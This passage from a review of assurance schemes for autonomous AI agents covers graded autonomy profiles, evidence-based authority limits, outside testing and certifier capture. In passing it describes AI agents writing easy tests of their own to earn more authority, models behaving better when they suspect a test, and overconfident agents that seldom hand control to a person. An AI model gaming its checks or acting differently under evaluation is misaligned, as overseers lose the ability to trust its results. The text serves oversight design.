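A firm can reach different levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, but the overall level is the lowest of the four. A bank that pays for an independent test of its controls and merely asserts the rest still has a Level 1 profile. The scheme also sets minimum conditions that a good average can't offset. For example, the coding agent gets no profile if it attempts a catastrophic action during testing.

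Hsu and colleagues require evidence that people are reviewing the agent's work, beyond a setting that requires human approval. This evidence includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Evaluators can also insert wrong but harmless proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the profile has to record a higher level of autonomy. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so their approvals could not have supported a claim of careful human approval.

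### Authority that changes with the evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes limits on an agent's autonomy that move up and down, unlike a certificate or profile, which is either valid or void. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling. Software that the agent can't alter then checks which evidence is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. For example, tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain valid when prices start to swing, but they no longer show that the agent can cope. A policy written in advance converts the evidence that still applies into a limit at or below the ceiling.

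Shajari tested this with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence from normal markets supported orders of up to $10,000 without approval. When the simulated market entered an untested state, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice trades for a person to approve. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. With the same evidence, a more risk-tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live up to $5,000, so someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

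The software also refused an order that arrived after a cut in authority, even though it had authorised the order before the cut. It ignored an irrelevant change to a dashboard's colours. These results show that the software follows its rules when someone tells it what has changed, but not that it would detect a real change in time. Shajari also didn't test gradual promotion, which is harder to justify than a return to limits that earlier evidence had supported.

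In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), an agent's authority can be reduced at any time without evidence, but it can increase only if the agent's record meets a condition in the original grant, and never above a fixed ceiling. The paper warns that this condition provides no security if the agent can manufacture the evidence. For example, suppose an agent may release software after 50 tests pass. If it writes the tests itself, as the builder did in Sion and April's experiment, it can write 50 easy ones. Only the ceiling then limits its authority, so the user should choose a ceiling they would accept the agent reaching tomorrow.

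### What the agent's own estimate can change

These proposals give the agent's self-estimate little or no power to increase its authority.

| Proposal | Is the self-estimate evidence? | Can a low estimate reduce autonomy? | Can a high estimate raise the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | It has no stated role | Only if the developer designs the agent that way | No |
| Tuan and Sanyal | No, the graded scenarios are | Yes, at the level where the agent escalates when its confidence is low | No |
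| Hsu and colleagues | Its accuracy is one of the things tested | Yes, where the agent asks for help when uncertain | No |
| Shajari | It could be, if it is valid and applies to current conditions | Yes, if the policy provides for it | Not by itself |
| *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* | That depends on the grant | Yes, a reduction needs no evidence | Only if the grant accepts it as evidence |

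Shajari writes that an increase "does not arise from the agent's own assertion", and treats measures of uncertainty as possible evidence, not as decisions.

Letting an agent's own estimate reduce its autonomy but never raise it protects people only if the agent reports its doubts. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were confident about most of their failures. Under such a rule, they would seldom have handed control to a person and would have worked at the limit of their autonomy nearly all the time. A tester who assumes that the agent will ask for help when it needs to could therefore set that limit too high. Hsu and colleagues propose testing the handover itself, including whether the agent asks at the right moments and how long the person needs to take control.

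### Who tests AI models now

Developers mostly test their own models and decide for themselves whether to release them. According to Hsu and colleagues, developers, vendors and benchmark bodies vouch for model evaluations, which take place before a release and when the version changes.

A developer has good reason to find faults before its customers do. But if it writes the standard, runs the tests and makes the decision, it can choose a standard that its model will pass. If it sometimes holds a model back, that doesn't show outsiders how often it releases one they would have failed.

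Outside testing is mostly voluntary. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, studied more than 30 leading AI systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The research covered autonomous behaviour, among other topics, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). This is substantial experience, but testing a model can't cover every agent that businesses build on it, each with its own tools and passwords.

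Legal requirements for outside checks are patchy. The EU's AI Act will leave the checking of most high-risk systems to their providers. Tuan and Sanyal report that Vietnam's 2025 AI law makes verification compulsory for AI in banking and insurance, with compliance due in September 2027. In April 2026, by contrast, US federal regulators excluded AI agents from their guidance to banks on managing the risks of models. Hsu and colleagues say this has left banks unsure what supervisors expect.

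### Models that suspect a test

Outside testers can judge only the behaviour they observe. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use, the test results will mislead them.

If a model suspected a test in 95% of an outsider's test cases, that alone wouldn't show that the suspicion made it behave better. To behave well only in tests, it would also have to recognise when it was not being tested. If it suspected a test in 90% of real tasks as well, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use, and the test results might be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, it could behave quite differently in tests and in real use, as Volkswagen's cars did. How often the model suspects a test in real use matters as much as how often it does so in tests, and the developer is usually better placed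 than an outsider to measure the rate in real use.

Hsu and colleagues propose a shared benchmark with hidden scenarios that change over time, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test. A model might still detect that the situation is artificial, which they list as an open problem. Testing an agent inside the firm that uses it, with the firm's real tools and data, gives it fewer clues that it is being tested.

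The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes two further kinds of oversight: monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Checking a random sample of real actions mostly avoids the problem of models recognising staged tests, but the agent has already acted by then. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how monitoring and investigation could also become harder.

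### Cost and the supply of assessors

Hsu and colleagues expect Levels 1 and 2 to be inexpensive and Level 3 to cost more, but they give no prices. Suppose a bank renews the profiles of 125 agents every month, or 1,500 renewals a year. If each renewal required an independent assessment that took one person five working days, the bank would need about 34 full-time assessors. If only the ten riskiest agents needed Level 3, three assessors would be enough.

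A firm can also save work by building its agents on a shared platform. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an assessor would verify the platform's limits once, and every agent built on it could rely on that result. But a flaw in the platform would void all those agents' profiles.

Hsu and colleagues have not yet decided what would qualify an assessor or which conflicts of interest would rule one out. Assessors at Level 3 would at least use the same test software as the firms, so they wouldn't have to invent a method for each agent.

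Hsu and colleagues also raise the possibility of a registry that checks a sample of the profiles firms submit. Checking 5% of the 1,500 renewals would take two assessors. At that rate, by the earlier inspection condition, the penalty for a false profile would have to be at least twenty times what the firm gained from it, even if checks always detected false profiles.

### Delay

An outside check can also delay improvements. If a developer updates its model every six weeks and each assessment takes three weeks, customers will spend half their time waiting for a version that already exists. They can usually keep using the old version, so the delay is tolerable for most updates, but not for one that fixes a security hole.

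Feng and colleagues would let small changes through with less testing, as would Hsu and colleagues, so someone has to decide what counts as small. A new model version may look like a minor update and still change when the agent asks for help. A developer that makes that decision alone can avoid the outside check by calling every change minor. A published list of changes that always require a new test would leave less room for this, and Hsu and colleagues include such a list in every profile.

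### Capture of the certifier

An outside body may favour the companies it judges, especially if they choose and pay it, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider a certifier that is biased against the agents it judges. Under their proposal, a website could no longer refuse a certified AI agent just because it is automated, if a customer has authorised it to use an account. If the website did the certifying, it might fail a safe agent to protect its advertising or its own AI assistant.

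Zhang and Xu think a government certifier would avoid that conflict but might be too slow and know too little about the technology. When a website competes with the agents it judges, they favour independent auditors under public oversight. They also recommend publishing the standards, letting developers appeal, and holding auditors liable for grossly negligent reviews. Their economic model doesn't settle who should certify, so this part of their argument rests on general reasoning. The Gujarat results partly support it, but suggest that the rules should also cover who chooses and pays the auditor.

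Strict standards can favour large companies, which can more easily afford to meet them. Zhang and Xu would address this by matching the requirements to the task, so that an agent that compares products faces a lighter check than one that makes payments. Permission for one task would not carry over to the other.
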